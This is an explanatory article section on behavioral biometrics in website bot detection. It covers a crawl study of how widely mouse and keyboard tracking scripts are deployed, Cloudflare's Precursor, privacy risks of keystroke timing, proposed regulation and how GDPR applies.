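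### Who collects the data, and for what

All of these systems record how people behave, usually without their noticing. To measure how common this is, Bara and colleagues used a modified browser that tracks mouse and keyboard data through a page's scripts and shows when that data is sent to a server. A program visited each page, moved the pointer, clicked, typed and scrolled. The researchers then filtered the scripts with machine-learning classifiers and checked the remaining ones by hand to find those made for behavioral biometrics.

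| Pages visited | Websites | With a confirmed script |
|---|---|---|
| Main pages of popular sites | 13,278 | 41 (0.31%) |
| Login pages of US banks | 462 | 21 (4.55%) |
| Login pages of other popular sites | 500 | 5 (1.0%) |
| Checkout pages of Shopify stores | 507 | 0, with another 188 (37%) uncertain |

The true figures are probably higher. The researchers excluded companies that offer behavioral biometrics only as one of several services. Some sites also detected and blocked their crawler, and sites with strong bot detection may well be the ones that use such scripts. The crawl took place in March and April 2025, over a year before Precursor appeared on tens of thousands of websites.

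Security accounts for only a small part of the mouse and keyboard data collection. On the popular sites, 2,913 scripts sent out such data, and the researchers identified 50 as behavioral biometrics and 36 as possible cases. Many of the rest produced heatmaps of where visitors click, recordings of visits that the site's owner can replay, or general statistics. Visitors can't tell which kind of script is running. Data collected to catch bots could also be used to track people for advertising, a danger that Cloudflare mentions too.

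Cloudflare says that Precursor records when keys are pressed but not which keys, and that it doesn't connect its signals to user accounts or lasting profiles. Leaving out the characters protects passwords and private messages, but it doesn't make the data anonymous, because keystroke dynamics recognizes people by the timing of their key presses. Users' privacy therefore depends mainly on Cloudflare not building profiles, which outsiders can't easily check.

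Bara and colleagues recommend that the law require companies to disclose what they collect, why, and with whom they share it. They also recommend summarizing the data on the visitor's device, limiting how long companies keep it, requiring regular outside audits, and restricting obfuscation (deliberately making code hard to read). They see little justification for the obfuscation of Precursor's script, since most of the analysis happens on the server. A vendor could reply that a readable script would make it easier for bots to send convincing fake events. Giving auditors a readable copy in confidence would largely address both concerns.

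In the European Union, the legal rules depend on how a company uses the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts behavioral data as biometric if it comes from technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification, and it restricts the use of biometric data for that purpose. Continuous authentication compares a user with a stored profile to confirm who they are, so it seems to fall under these restrictions. Sorting visitors into humans and machines doesn't require identifying anyone, but the same recordings could later be used to identify people. Even without identification, the ordinary rules on personal data can still apply.

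Bara and colleagues also propose that users should be able to opt out. This is a problem for bot detection, because attackers would be the first to do it. A site could offer people who opt out a different check, such as a hardware key or an anonymous token, as long as it is no harder to pass than the tracking it replaces.
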